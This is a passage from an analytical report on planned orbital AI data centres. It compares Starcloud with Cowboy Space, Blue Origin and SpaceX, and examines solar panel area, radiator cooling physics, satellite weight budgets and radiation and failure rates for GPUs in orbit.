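Of the companies that have flown nothing, Cowboy Space is the most similar to Starcloud in size and ambition. It was called Aetherflux until May 2026 and began with a plan to collect solar power in orbit and beam it to Earth by laser. Its proposed satellites would each weigh 20 to 25 tonnes and produce one megawatt, enough for just under 800 GPUs (New Space Economy, 2026). A fleet of 20,000 would produce 20 gigawatts, the same as Starcloud's goal, with less than a quarter as many satellites.

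Cowboy's design weighs 20 to 25 kg per kilowatt, compared with 15 kg for Starcloud-3, probably partly because Cowboy plans to turn the upper stage of its own rocket into the data centre, so the weight includes a rocket stage. Cowboy has to develop that rocket as well as the satellite, which gives it more ways to fail, but it would not depend on SpaceX for launches.

Investors valued Cowboy at $2 billion in May, when it had no data centre in orbit. Both that valuation and Starcloud's seem to reflect what investors will currently pay for a credible team in a fashionable field.

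Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, applied for Project Sunrise in March 2026. It has its own large rocket, New Glenn, and Bezos's wealth behind it, so it could build at a scale that Starcloud would have to raise billions to match. It has published much less about its satellites than SpaceX has.

Starcloud also doesn't have exclusive access to Nvidia's space hardware. Nvidia names Cowboy as a user of the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, and Orbital says later versions of its satellites could carry it. If all of these companies can buy the same chips, Starcloud will have to compete on its satellites' weight, ability to shed heat and manufacturing cost.

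### SpaceX and Musk's forecasts

SpaceX applied to the FCC on 30 January 2026 for up to one million satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km. It called the system a first step towards a civilisation that can harness the Sun's full power, according to the FCC's summary of the application, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). On 25 November the FCC approved part of the plan with conditions and deferred the rest, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026). This was the first American approval of its kind, so Starcloud and the other applicants were still waiting.

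The first satellite design, AI1, is close in size to Starcloud-3, which would probably have about 180 kilowatts of computing. SpaceX's product page listed AI1 at 150 kilowatts at peak and 120 on average. By late August those figures had risen to 250 and 175, according to Channel Insider's *SpaceXAI and Nvidia Take AI Into Orbit* (2026).

The two designs also weigh nearly the same for the power they produce. SpaceX says AI1 will produce 70 kilowatts per ton, or about 14 kg per kilowatt, compared with 15 kg for Starcloud-3. That is mildly encouraging for Starcloud, since SpaceX knows satellite weights from having put more than 11,000 in orbit. But both figures are for planned satellites, and neither company has flown one with panels and radiators that light for their output.

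A million satellites at 120 kilowatts each would supply 120 gigawatts, the total given in Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026). This is slightly more than the average power the IEA expects all the world's data centres to draw in 2030.

When SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026, Musk estimated that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. He also described launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, which at 100 kilowatts per tonne would add 100 gigawatts of computing. In July he wrote on X that "space is the only way to scale at scale".

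Musk now expects SpaceX to launch the first AI1 in the last quarter of 2027 and a larger deployment to follow in 2028. To meet the forecast that space will be cheapest by early 2029, SpaceX would have to undercut every data centre on the ground little more than a year after launching its first satellite. The annual target is even further off. AI1's published efficiency is below 100 kilowatts per tonne, and launching a million tonnes a year would take 10,000 flights by a rocket that carries 100 tonnes, which is more than one an hour.

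Musk's predictions about his companies often come true years late or not at all. For example, he once aimed to land cargo on Mars in 2022. The FCC's deadlines are much looser than his. SpaceX must begin deployment by November 2033, reach 10% of the million satellites by 2035 and half by November 2038. To get from 10% to half in that time, SpaceX would still have to launch more than 100,000 satellites a year.

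SpaceX is Starcloud's most dangerous competitor. It is building a factory in Bastrop, Texas, that it says could produce thousands of AI satellites, starting as soon as late 2027. If both companies were a year late, SpaceX would still be first. It would also pay only its own costs for launches, which Starcloud has to buy.

### How Starcloud's offer differs from SpaceX's

Starcloud mainly wants to rent out a "box" in orbit for other companies' chips. It also hopes to sell computing directly to other satellites, according to *Data Centers in Space* (Rising, 2026). Starcloud does not develop leading AI models, so a customer that does would not be paying a rival.

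SpaceX would own nearly everything from the rocket to the AI model. Its combined business, SpaceXAI, develops the Grok models, which need a great deal of computing. NVIDIA (2026) described the first Starmind satellite as an extension of the infrastructure behind Grok. SpaceX also plans to make its own AI chips with Tesla and would send results to the ground through its Starlink network.

As of August, SpaceXAI had not disclosed any outside customers for computing in orbit, which supports Johnston's view that SpaceX will mostly serve Musk's own companies, at least at first.

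But the difference is smaller than Johnston suggests. SpaceX already rents computing to Anthropic and Google (Tech Times, *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling*, 2026). That computing must be on the ground, since no AI1 has flown. Both customers develop models that compete with Grok, so they evidently care more about getting chips than about who owns them. SpaceX also says AI1 can carry computing modules from any supplier, which would let it offer something very similar to Starcloud's box.

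Starcloud's independence will therefore matter most to customers with a reason to avoid SpaceX. A government might want a second supplier, for instance, or a company might want to keep control of its own hardware. These could be good customers, but there probably aren't enough of them to fill 88,000 satellites. To win other customers, Starcloud would have to match SpaceX's prices while buying its launches from SpaceX.

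### Investors' doubts

The best-known sceptic is Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, who dismissed Musk's plan at a shareholder meeting on 23 June 2026. *Softbank CEO dismisses Elon Musk’s extraterrestrial data center idea* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his argument that the main benefit of orbit is cheaper electricity, which is a small part of a data centre's cost next to chips and other hardware. He expected the cost of launching and maintaining the equipment to cancel out the saving, and communication with the ground to add delays. He also thought orbital data centres would arrive too late, because the next few years matter far more in AI than "what might happen a decade or so from now".

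Son has a financial interest in data centres on the ground. SoftBank initially committed $19 billion to Stargate, the OpenAI-led project to build data centres across the United States, and Gizmodo points out that it has also promised billions to OpenAI itself. If orbital computing became cheap soon, some of that spending would look like a mistake. Musk has at least as strong a reason to argue the opposite, so both men's arguments have to be judged on their merits.

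The argument that electricity is too small a share of total costs to justify moving to orbit is strong, but it leaves out speed. Starcloud and SpaceX also promise power sooner, which can be worth more than cheap power to a company with idle chips. However, the small share also means companies can afford turbines and batteries on the ground, which further weakens the case for orbit. The objection about signal delay is the weakest, because a signal takes only a few milliseconds to reach low Earth orbit. Son's point about timing is the hardest to answer, because no company plans to launch commercial AI satellites in large numbers before late 2027, and by then developers on the ground will have added many gigawatts.

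Nicolas Owens of the research firm Morningstar wrote in June that SpaceX's new shareholders were paying a premium of $72 a share for its orbital data centre ambitions. Gadget Review's *Softbank CEO Calls SpaceX's Orbital AI Bet Overpriced* reported that Morningstar gave the orbital AI scenario a 7% probability. Owens added that the more likely an investor thinks cost-competitive orbital computing is, the more reasonable the price becomes. SpaceX's shares had fallen sharply from their peak by August, though investors may have sold for reasons other than doubts about orbital computing.

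If orbital computing failed, SpaceX shareholders would still own a rocket company and an internet service, but Starcloud's investors would be left with very little. If Starcloud had the same 7% chance of success and were worthless otherwise, it would have to be worth about $33 billion on success for the August investors to break even on average. Starcloud will certainly need to sell more shares, which would push that figure higher. Venture investors make bets like this, and a company running several gigawatts of computing could be worth far more than $33 billion. Most of Starcloud's investors presumably think the odds are better than 7%.

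## Power from sunlight and cooling without air

Those odds depend partly on whether a satellite of about three tonnes can generate 200 kilowatts and shed the same amount as heat. On the published estimates, both the solar panels and the radiators would have to be much lighter than existing hardware, and the panels could weigh at least as much as the radiators, although sceptics usually focus on the cooling.

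### Staying in sunlight

A satellite in an ordinary low orbit circles the Earth about every 95 minutes and spends roughly a third of that time in shadow, as the consultancy BCG notes. To run its chips continuously, it would need batteries for the dark part of each orbit and extra panels to recharge them. A formula in *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives the extra panel capacity as more than 50%.

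The dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit planned for Starcloud-3 avoids most of this, because the Sun stays to one side of the satellite throughout each orbit. The orbit keeps this alignment because the Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the pull of the bulge slowly turns the plane of the orbit. At a height of 600 km and an angle of about 98 degrees to the equator, the plane turns by just under one degree a day, which matches the Earth's motion round the Sun. If the plane stayed fixed in space, the orbit would drift off the line between day and night within weeks.

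The orbit still has eclipses, because the Earth's axis leans by about 23 degrees. Around one of the two solstices, part of the orbit passes through the shadow behind a pole. By Turyshev's geometry, a satellite at 600 km would have eclipses for about three months a year, lasting up to 20 minutes per orbit and adding up to about 4% of the year. At 1,000 km the longest eclipse would still last 13 minutes. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a height of about 1,600 km to avoid eclipses altogether, but a rocket can carry less to that height, and the chips would receive more radiation there.

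Starcloud-3 would have only small batteries. Running at full power through a 20-minute eclipse would take about 70 kilowatt-hours. With the most favourable battery figures in Turyshev's paper, that would require 360 kg of batteries, an eighth of the satellite's weight. Starcloud would probably do better to slow or pause the chips. It would lose little computing over a year, but in the worst weeks about a fifth of the satellites would be in the dark at any moment, and the others would have to take over their work.

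In the same weeks, sunlight also hits the orbit about 31 degrees from head-on, so panels that cannot tilt to follow the Sun would lose about a seventh of their light.

### How much panel 200 kilowatts needs

Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,361 watts per square metre. A panel on the ground gets about 1,000 watts per square metre under a clear midday sky, and much less or nothing at other times. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, assumes that panels average 28% to 32% of full output at good sites on the ground and 95% in a dawn-dusk orbit. With the stronger sunlight, an orbital panel would therefore get four to five times as much energy a year as one on the ground. Forethought's own range is three to five times.

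The area a satellite needs is its power divided by the sunlight per square metre and by the efficiency of the cells. For 200 kilowatts:

- at 30% efficiency, 200,000 ÷ (1,361 × 0.30) = about 490 square metres
- at 20% efficiency, 200,000 ÷ (1,361 × 0.20) = about 735 square metres

These areas equal two to three tennis courts, which fits Starcloud's description of its panels. But they apply only to new panels with perfect wiring. Turyshev expects the electronics between the panels and the satellite's power supply to lose 5% to 12% of the energy, and radiation damages solar cells over time.

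Ageing affects some types of solar cell more than others. Spacecraft have traditionally used cells made of three layers of different semiconductors, which can reach about 30% efficiency. Forethought cites data from a Chinese satellite whose cells of this type lost only about 0.2% of their power a year. But they cost $50 to $100 per watt, so the cells for a 200-kilowatt satellite would cost more than $10 million. SpaceX's Starlink satellites instead use ordinary silicon cells, which cost $0.20 to $0.50 per watt. Forethought assumes that these are 20% efficient and lose 8% of their remaining power each year, which leaves 66% of the original power after five years.

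A satellite with silicon cells that must still produce 200 kilowatts after five years therefore needs about 1.5 times as much panel area at launch. Together with a 10% loss in the electronics, this raises the area from 735 to about 1,240 square metres. The expensive cells would need only about 550. Turyshev's base case for a one-megawatt data centre, scaled down to 200 kilowatts, comes to 1,130 square metres. SpaceX gives a more favourable figure of 250 watts per square metre for its planned AI1 satellite, according to Quartz (2026). At that rate, 200 kilowatts would need 800 square metres.

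If Starcloud's 200 kilowatts is the output of new silicon panels, the satellite would produce only about 132 kilowatts by the end of its five-year life. That may be acceptable, because some of the chips will have failed by then. Forethought suggests that designers could save weight by letting the power decline along with the number of working chips.

The weight of the panels is a bigger problem than their area. Forethought calculates from the specifications of Starlink V3, SpaceX's newest internet satellite, that its solar array produces 91 watts per kilogram. An array of that type would have to weigh 2.2 tonnes to produce 200 kilowatts when new, and 3.5 tonnes, more than the whole of Starcloud-3, to keep up that output for five years. Forethought also models a stripped-down array that produces 189 watts per kilogram, which would weigh 1.1 tonnes in the first case and 1.7 in the second. Starcloud-3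 is plausible only with an array close to this lighter design.

### Why cold space does not cool a chip

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Longest Path Search's *Cooling in space* (2026) describes a GPU as a machine that turns electricity into heat, with some useful computation as a side effect. Removing 200 kilowatts of heat is routine on the ground, where fans or pumped water carry it from the chips to the surrounding air.

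A satellite can lose heat only by emitting infrared light, which is a slow process at the temperatures that chips can stand. A hot object in air or water cools quickly because the air or water touching it carries the heat away, but a vacuum has almost nothing to do that, which is why a vacuum flask keeps coffee hot. In *The hype is real for space-based data centres. So are the challenges*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Pan (2026) estimates that a radiator at 20 °C removes heat over 1,000 times more slowly per square metre than water does from an AI chip. The low temperature of space, about −270 °C, helps a little because almost no infrared comes back from it.

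To reach the radiator, heat passes from the chip through its packaging into a cold plate, a metal block with channels for liquid. A pump moves the liquid to the radiator panels, where it gives up its heat, and then back to the chips. If the coolant is water and warms by 10 °C as it passes the chips, removing 200 kilowatts of heat requires a flow of nearly five litres a second. According to TechSpot, AI1 is more likely to use ammonia, as the International Space Station does, but Bargatin and colleagues prefer water.

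Heat flows only from warmer to cooler material, so the temperature drops at every step and the radiator is always cooler than the chips. Designers can reduce the drop by pumping the liquid faster, but the pump then uses more power, which also ends up as heat.

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

**P = εσAT⁴**

- P is the radiated power in watts.
- ε (epsilon) is the emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 for how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter. Good radiator coatings reach about 0.9.
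- σ (sigma) is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power.
- A is the area of the radiating surface in square metres. A flat panel that radiates from both sides has twice the surface of one face.
- T is the temperature of the surface in kelvin, which is the temperature in Celsius plus 273.

At 60 °C, each square metre of a two-sided panel with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates 1,255 watts, so a 200-kilowatt satellite would need about 160 square metres of panels. At 20 °C, each square metre radiates only 752 watts, and the satellite would need 266 square metres.

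### The heat that comes in

Radiators near the Earth also absorb heat from direct sunlight, from sunlight that the Earth reflects and from infrared light that the Earth emits. White coatings absorb little sunlight, only 9% in the case of the paint that Forethought assumes. But a coating that emits infrared well also absorbs it well at the same wavelengths, so the radiator absorbs most of the Earth's infrared that falls on it.

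Forethought originally missed this and applied the 9% figure to the Earth's infrared as well as to sunlight, calculating a net heat loss of 633 watts per square metre at 20 °C. A reader pointed out the error, and the corrected figure is 585 watts, about 8% lower. Pan quotes the same 633 watts from the Starcloud founders' 2024 white paper, so the mistake probably goes back to Starcloud's own design.

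In *Will we really put data centers in space*, an online discussion of the Forethought report, another reader found a second problem. The calculation included heat leaving both faces of the panel but heat arriving from the Earth at only one. With both corrections, the net loss at 20 °C falls to 522 watts per square metre, 18% below the original figure. Forethought accepted the first correction and treated the second as a reasonable worst case for low orbits. It estimated the effect at about 1% of the total cost of an orbital data centre.

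The corrected absorption is about 250 watts per square metre of panel if one face is in full sunlight. The table shows how much that adds to the radiator of a 200-kilowatt satellite.

| Radiator temperature | Panel area, emission only | Panel area with absorbed heat |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 266 m² | about 400 m² |
| 40 °C | 204 m² | about 275 m² |
| 60 °C | 160 m² | about 200 m² |
| 80 °C | 126 m² | about 150 m² |

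Half of the absorbed heat is direct sunlight, which a satellite can avoid by turning its radiators edge-on to the Sun. This is easier in a dawn-dusk orbit than in most others because the Sun's direction hardly changes during the day. In its reply, Forethought estimates that edge-on radiators at 675 km would lose about 650 watts per square metre at 20 °C, slightly more than the original, mistaken figure. The reader objected that the radiators would then face the backs of the solar panels, which are hotter than the Earth. The size of this effect depends on the satellite's layout, which Starcloud has not published in enough detail to check.

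Ultraviolet light and contamination also darken white paint over time, so it absorbs more sunlight. If the absorbed share doubled from 9% to 18%, a panel with one face in full sunlight would take in about 140 watts more per square metre. That would remove more than a quarter of its cooling capacity at 20 °C and about a seventh at 60 °C. Edge-on radiators would lose much less capacity, because only light reflected from the Earth would reach their faces. Ageing solar panels also reduce the problem, because a satellite that generates less power each year has less heat to get rid of.

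### Chip temperature sets the size of the radiator

Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so running the radiator hotter is the most effective way to make it smaller. Elon Musk has suggested making chips that run 20% hotter, measured in kelvin, to halve the weight of the radiator. His arithmetic is right, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.1. But Pan points out that the chips would have to run 50 to 70 °C hotter than they do now, which today's chips would not survive.

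Forethought says that modern GPUs start to slow themselves down at 83 to 85 °C, and that the coolant usually has to be 15 to 25 °C cooler than the chip. In practice, this limits the coolant to a fairly narrow range of 40 to 60 °C.

Hotter chips also do less work for the same electricity, because their transistors leak more current and need a higher voltage. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) estimates that raising the coolant from 45 to 60 °C would make Nvidia's Rubin GPU use 29% more energy for each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model generates. The estimate is an extrapolation from a single published operating point, so the exact number is uncertain.

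If it is roughly right, a radiator at about 45 °C looks more sensible for Starcloud-3 than the hotter one. The hotter radiator would be about a sixth smaller, but a satellite with a fixed 200 kilowatts would generate 22% fewer tokens. With absorbed heat included, the 45 °C radiator would need about 250 square metres of panel, roughly the area of a tennis court.

SpaceX seems to have chosen a hotter design. 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Unveiled Their First ‘AI Satellite’* (2026) reports that AI1 has a 110-square-metre radiator for an average of 120 kilowatts of computing and a peak of 150. If the panels have that area and radiate from both faces, the radiation law implies that they run at roughly 57 to 65 °C on average and 74 to 81 °C at the peak. The peak temperatures are above the coolant temperatures Forethought considers practical, so AI1 could probably run at peak power only in short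 bursts. The 110 square metres cannot be the combined area of both faces, because the radiator would then have to run at well over 100 °C, which is too hot for current chips.

At AI1's later average of 175 kilowatts, the same radiator would have to run at around 90 °C all the time, so the company has presumably enlarged it or expects chips that tolerate more heat.

### How much the radiators would weigh

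Pan bases his case against orbital data centres on the International Space Station's main cooling system, which sheds 70 kilowatts of heat with radiators that weigh about seven tonnes, or 10 watts per kilogram. At that rate, a one-megawatt data centre would need 100 tonnes of radiators, ten times the weight of its computers, and Starcloud-3 would need 20 tonnes.

The comparison is too harsh, partly because engineers designed the station's radiators in the 1990s for a crewed outpost, where weight mattered less than it would for a data centre. Forethought puts the system at about 13 watts per kilogram and says its ammonia leaves the radiators at about −40 °C. Running the same surface at 20 to 40 °C would make it radiate 2.5 to 3.3 times as much heat.

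The rest of Forethought's improvement comes from lighter materials. Its cautious design is a carbon fibre panel 1.5 mm thick at 20 °C. With pipes and pumps, it weighs 3.6 kg per square metre and gets rid of about 175 watts of heat per kilogram. A more ambitious honeycomb panel at 40 °C weighs 2.4 kg per square metre and gets rid of about 360 watts per kilogram. The readers' two corrections lower these figures to about 145 and 315 watts per kilogram, so Starcloud-3 would need between 0.6 and 1.4 tonnes of radiator.

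Nobody has flown a radiator this light at close to the necessary size. The best evidence comes from carbon composite radiators that NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center has built and tested on the ground. Forethought estimates that a complete system using them would reject about 90 watts of heat per kilogram, or weigh 2.2 tonnes for 200 kilowatts. Turyshev allows 2 to 10 kg per square metre, because a real radiator also needs hinges, spare loops and valves that can isolate a section after debris punctures it. Forethought's designs are near the bottom of that range.

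Bargatin and colleagues are even more optimistic. Their data centre would be a chain of thousands of small units on a tether several kilometres long. Each unit would shed 2 kilowatts of heat through a 2-by-3-metre radiator weighing about 5 kg, or 400 watts per kilogram. Small radiators can be lighter because the coolant travels only a metre or two. The team calls its thermal design preliminary.

Starcloud-3's three tonnes must include the panels, the radiators and the computers. Pan estimates that current computer racks weigh about 10 tonnes per megawatt, or two tonnes for 200 kilowatts. Nvidia aims to cut that weight to a third in Kyber Galaxy, its system for orbit, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026). The table combines these figures with the estimates for panels and radiators.

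| Part of a 200-kilowatt satellite | Lightest estimates | Closer to existing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels (200 kW when new) | 1.1 t | 2.2 t |
| Radiators | 0.6 t | 2.2 t |
| Computers | 0.7 t | 2.0 t |
| **Total** | **2.4 t** | **6.4 t** |

The lightest estimates leave about 0.6 tonnes for the frame, thrusters, propellant, laser terminals and batteries. That is tight, because Turyshev's lowest figures for similar items come to about a third of a tonne for a satellite with half the power. Starcloud's target is therefore possible in theory, but only if the panels, radiators and computers are all close to the lightest that engineers think they can build. With hardware closer to what exists now, the satellite would weigh more than twice as much, and each rocket would carry fewer than half as many satellites.

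Turyshev's own estimate is closer to the second column. In his base case, panels, batteries and radiators together weigh 29.4 kg per kilowatt of computing, about twice the figure Starcloud gives for its entire satellite. The rest of the spacecraft brings the total to between 34 and 59 kg per kilowatt.

### Whether cooling rules the idea out

The radiation law does not rule out orbital data centres. A radiator the size of a tennis court is large for a satellite, but smaller than the solar array the same satellite needs. Pan is right that promoters who say space is cold ignore the difficulty of shedding heat without air. But his conclusion that engineers need thermal and communications systems "orders of magnitude beyond anything that exists today" relies heavily on a comparison with the space station. Cooling has to improve on NASA's prototypes by a factor of two to four.

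Forethought concludes that cooling would be only 2% to 5% of the total cost, less than data centres on the ground spend on it. The 2% to 5% estimate is reasonable if the radiators work, but the comparison with the ground is weaker. In the online discussion, a reader cited a US National Renewable Energy Laboratory study that put cooling on the ground at about $0.7 billion per gigawatt, a quarter of what Forethought had assumed. The reader doubted that cooling in space would be cheaper, but agreed that it would not make the project uneconomic.

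BCG is more cautious and expects cooling to remain a main bottleneck. It rates cooling at 6 on NASA's scale of technology readiness, which runs from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a system proven in use, and expects cooling to take another five to ten years to reach 9. Starcloud wants to start flying Starcloud-3 well before then, in 2028.

Part of BCG's analysis looks too pessimistic. BCG says a 100-kilowatt satellite needs about 400 square metres of radiator, which means each square metre sheds 250 watts, half the corrected figure for a two-sided panel at 20 °C. BCG also expects lighter radiators to cut the area by up to 30%, and coolant that boils and condenses to cut it by a further 40%, to about 170 square metres. It acknowledges that SpaceX's 110-square-metre design suggests faster progress than expected. But its judgement about timing does not depend on the area. Large radiators have to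 unfold without leaking and then work for years without repair, and engineers can only learn how well they do that by flying them.

That evidence will start to arrive in 2027 if the companies keep to their schedules. Starcloud-2 will test a radiator with a twenty-fifth of the heat that Starcloud-3 would produce, and Kyber Galaxy is due to fly with a liquid loop and radiators that unfold in orbit. Nvidia has published the system's peak computing speed, but GeekRadar points out that there is no figure for its sustained speed.

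### Combining solar cells, chips and radiator in one panel

Gaalema and colleagues at the University of Austin propose spreading the chips over the back of the solar array, so that each panel powers its own chips and radiates the heat from its rear face. This would remove the need for a separate radiator. A startup called Sophia Space is developing flat tiles on the same principle.

Each of their panels is about 1.7 metres square and 6.4 mm thick and supplies 1 kilowatt to a small computing module in the middle. The solar cells on the front run at about 66 °C and radiate most of their own heat forwards. Behind them is a 4 mm gap, which insulates well in a vacuum, and then a vapour chamber, a sealed space 2 mm deep containing a little water. The water boils near the chips, the vapour spreads out and condenses on the cooler parts of the chamber, and a mesh draws the liquid back to the chips.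 This moves heat up to a metre without a pump. The aluminium back of the chamber then radiates the heat into space.

Pan rejects using the backs of solar panels as radiators, mainly because moving heat that far from the GPUs would require thick, heavy metal. Spreading the chips out across the panels removes most of that objection, because each chip's heat can stay within its own panel. The chips would be only about 6 °C warmer than the radiator.

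The paper compares its design with separate two-sided radiators at three temperatures. The 80 °C version assumes a better cooling system than any in use, with a temperature difference of only 25 °C between chip and radiator.

| | Combined panel | Separate, 45 °C | Separate, 60 °C | Separate, 80 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiator temperature | 35 °C | 45 °C | 60 °C | 80 °C |
| Chip temperature | 41 °C | 90 °C | 105 °C | 105 °C |
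| Radiator size compared with solar array | 100% | 41% | 34% | 27% |
| Chip speed | 2.60 GHz | 2.38 GHz | 2.05 GHz | 2.05 GHz |
| Energy per token | 0.204 J | 0.213 J | 0.274 J | 0.274 J |

The combined panel has by far the largest radiator, but the radiator also supports the solar cells, so they need no separate frame. The whole panel, including the chips, weighs 3.1 kg per square metre. Two hundred panels, enough for 200 kilowatts of computing, would weigh about 1.8 tonnes, less than the lightest estimate for the separate parts of Starcloud-3. Cooler chips should also fail less often, which matters when nobody can replace them. The improvement in energy per token is only about 4% over a separate radiator at 45 °C.

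A much larger satellite described in the paper would have 16 megawatts of computing and about 16,000 panels, which would roll out from a central hub into a strip 20 metres wide and 2.2 km long. It would fill one Starship and weigh 150 tonnes, or about 9 kg per kilowatt, compared with 15 kg for Starcloud-3.

The design depends on parts that do not exist yet. Every major component would be custom-made, including solar cells that combine silicon with perovskite, a newer material. The paper assumes these cells will be 27% efficient and weigh about half a kilogram per square metre, including their cover and wiring. The shielding and data links would also have to be spread over thousands of panels, whereas a conventional satellite could concentrate them in one box. The paper describes the 1,000 km orbit as free of eclipses, but by Turyshev's geometry it would have eclipses of up to 13 minutes around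 one solstice. The panels have no batteries, so the computing would stop during each eclipse.

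## Radiation, broken chips and the lack of repair

Starcloud expects its satellites to last about five years, and nobody will repair them in that time. The evidence so far suggests that ordinary breakdowns will disable more chips than radiation, the hazard people usually raise first.

### Two kinds of radiation damage

The Earth's magnetic field traps fast protons and electrons in belts around the planet. Other particles arrive from the Sun and, as cosmic rays, from outside the solar system.

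Some radiation damage builds up over years. Passing particles leave electric charge in the insulating layers of a chip's transistors. The trapped charge changes the voltage at which the transistors switch and makes them leak current, until some stop working. Engineers call this total ionizing dose and measure it in rads, a unit of absorbed radiation energy. The damage is mostly permanent. Forethought notes that the newest chips tolerate it better than older ones because their thinner insulating layers trap less charge.

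Radiation can also cause sudden harm. In a single-event effect, one particle changes a 1 to a 0 in the electronics, as the engineer Matt Lemke explains in an interview with NASA. This may cause a wrong answer or a crash, but the chip usually works normally after a correction or a restart. The exception is latch-up, a short circuit that can burn out the chip unless a safety circuit quickly cuts the power.

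The radiation dose rises sharply with altitude. Behind 10 mm of aluminium, Forethought estimates a yearly dose of about 50 rad at 400 km, 150 rad at 550 km and 1,000 to 2,000 rad at 800 km. At 800 to 1,000 km, where eclipses are shorter, chips could begin to degrade within one or two years.

### Shielding ordinary chips

Manufacturers can harden a chip against radiation by changing its circuits and materials. But few customers need such chips and each design takes years to test, so hardened chips are several generations behind commercial ones. Because they are also slower and more expensive, *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) rules them out for affordable AI in orbit. Starlink satellites do carry some hardened chips. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends combining hardened parts, for the functions that most need them, with commercial AI chips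 protected by layers of checks.

Aluminium shielding 2 to 5 mm thick reduces exposure to slower protons and electrons, but thicker shielding brings diminishing returns against cosmic rays, according to *Compute System Organization for High Frequency High Order Wavefront Sensing and Control* (2026).

Forethought calls shielding cheap because a 20 mm shell would cost about $200,000 to launch, at $500 per kilogram, and would protect chips worth $9 million. But at that price the shell would weigh 400 kg. That is two thirds of the weight left for everything else in a Starcloud-3, even with the lightest estimates for its panels, radiators and computers. A 10 mm shell would weigh about half as much, so it looks more realistic.

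Error-correcting memory repairs most flipped bits. It typically stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data, enough to repair one wrong bit and detect two. Forethought expects hundreds of flipped bits a day in the memory of an H100-class GPU, nearly all of them repairable. Errors in the arithmetic circuits are harder to catch. A satellite could do every calculation three times and take the majority answer, but that would use three times the power.

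### Google's proton-beam test

The best published evidence on how radiation affects a modern AI chip comes from Google. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a Trillium TPU and its host server in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. The protons started at 67 million electronvolts and lost some energy in a heatsink and circuit board before reaching the chip. During the test, the chip ran memory tests, arithmetic tests and a complete transformer, the type of model behind most AI chatbots.

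The team expected a dose of about 150 rad a year in orbit behind 10 mm of aluminium, or 750 rad over five years. The table converts the test results to that yearly dose.

| Problem | Dose in the test | At 150 rad a year |
|---|---|---|
| First irregularities in the chip's memory | 2,000 rad in total | after about 13 years |
| Permanent failure from accumulated dose | none up to 15,000 rad | none within 100 years |
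| Silent error in a calculation | one per 17 rad | about 9 a year per chip |
| Memory error beyond repair | one per 44 rad | about 3 a year per chip |
| Crash caused by the host's processor | one per 450 rad | one every 3 years |
| Crash caused by the host's memory | one per 400 rad | one every 2.7 years |

The high-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor, was the first part to show damage, at nearly three times the five-year radiation dose. Accumulated damage therefore looks like a minor problem in this orbit.

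Silent errors are a bigger problem because the chip does not report them. At one request per second, they would affect about one answer in three million, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider probably acceptable for inference. They do not reach a conclusion about training. A training run on 32,000 such chips would have about 770 silent errors a day. On the ground, engineers can trace repeated errors to a faulty server and remove it, but radiation would spread errors across all the chips.

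A single fault can also spoil many answers if it corrupts something the chip keeps using. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes a much smaller chip that gave corrupted output while its program kept running and the system's log, memory test and power readings looked normal. Regularly reloading the model from a protected copy would limit the damage.

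Forethought estimates 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable memory errors per GPU a year, at least 30 times fewer than Google's test implies. Forethought cites Google's rate as one error per 10 million inferences, which is about three a year at one inference per second. The higher figure is safer to use because it is based on a measurement.

The test has limits. Only one chip received the full 15,000 rad. Nvidia's chips may behave differently, although Forethought reports that NASA exposed some Nvidia GPUs to 6,000 rad without a permanent failure. Cosmic rays also include heavier particles, which deposit far more charge than protons and are more likely to cause latch-up. The beam delivered five years' dose in somewhere between 45 seconds and six hours, so the test could not show how radiation and ordinary ageing act together.

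### What one H100 in orbit can show

Starcloud tested for radiation at the Brookhaven particle accelerator, according to AI Outcomes' *Ep36 First GPU trains & inferences in space!* (2025). One aim of Starcloud-1 was to show that its hardware could process data reliably in orbit, and executives declared success a month after launch, GeekWire reported. Johnston has since said in ISS Tracker's *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites* that the company has "an enormous amount of telemetry" on its GPUs. Starcloud's mission page lists milestones but gives no error rates.

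Johnston says the H100 never needed a restart, which is encouraging, but one chip provides almost no evidence about failure rates. A chip has a 91% chance of surviving its first year if its type fails at 9% a year, and a 50% chance if its type fails at 50% a year, so one surviving chip is only weak evidence for the lower rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 9%, Starcloud would need to run about 32 chips for a year without a failure.

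Memory errors are frequent enough that even one chip can provide a useful error rate. Starcloud could make its flight much more informative by publishing its error counts, along with the satellite's altitude, its shielding and how long the chip ran.

### How Forethought arrives at 38%

Chips also break without any help from radiation. Forethought bases its estimate on *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in which Meta's engineers describe training a large language model on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days they had 419 unexpected interruptions, and they attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to GPU memory. Those two categories lead to Forethought's figures:

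- 148 + 72 = 220 faults, or 1.34% of the chips in 54 days
- 1.34% × 365 ÷ 54 = about 9% a year
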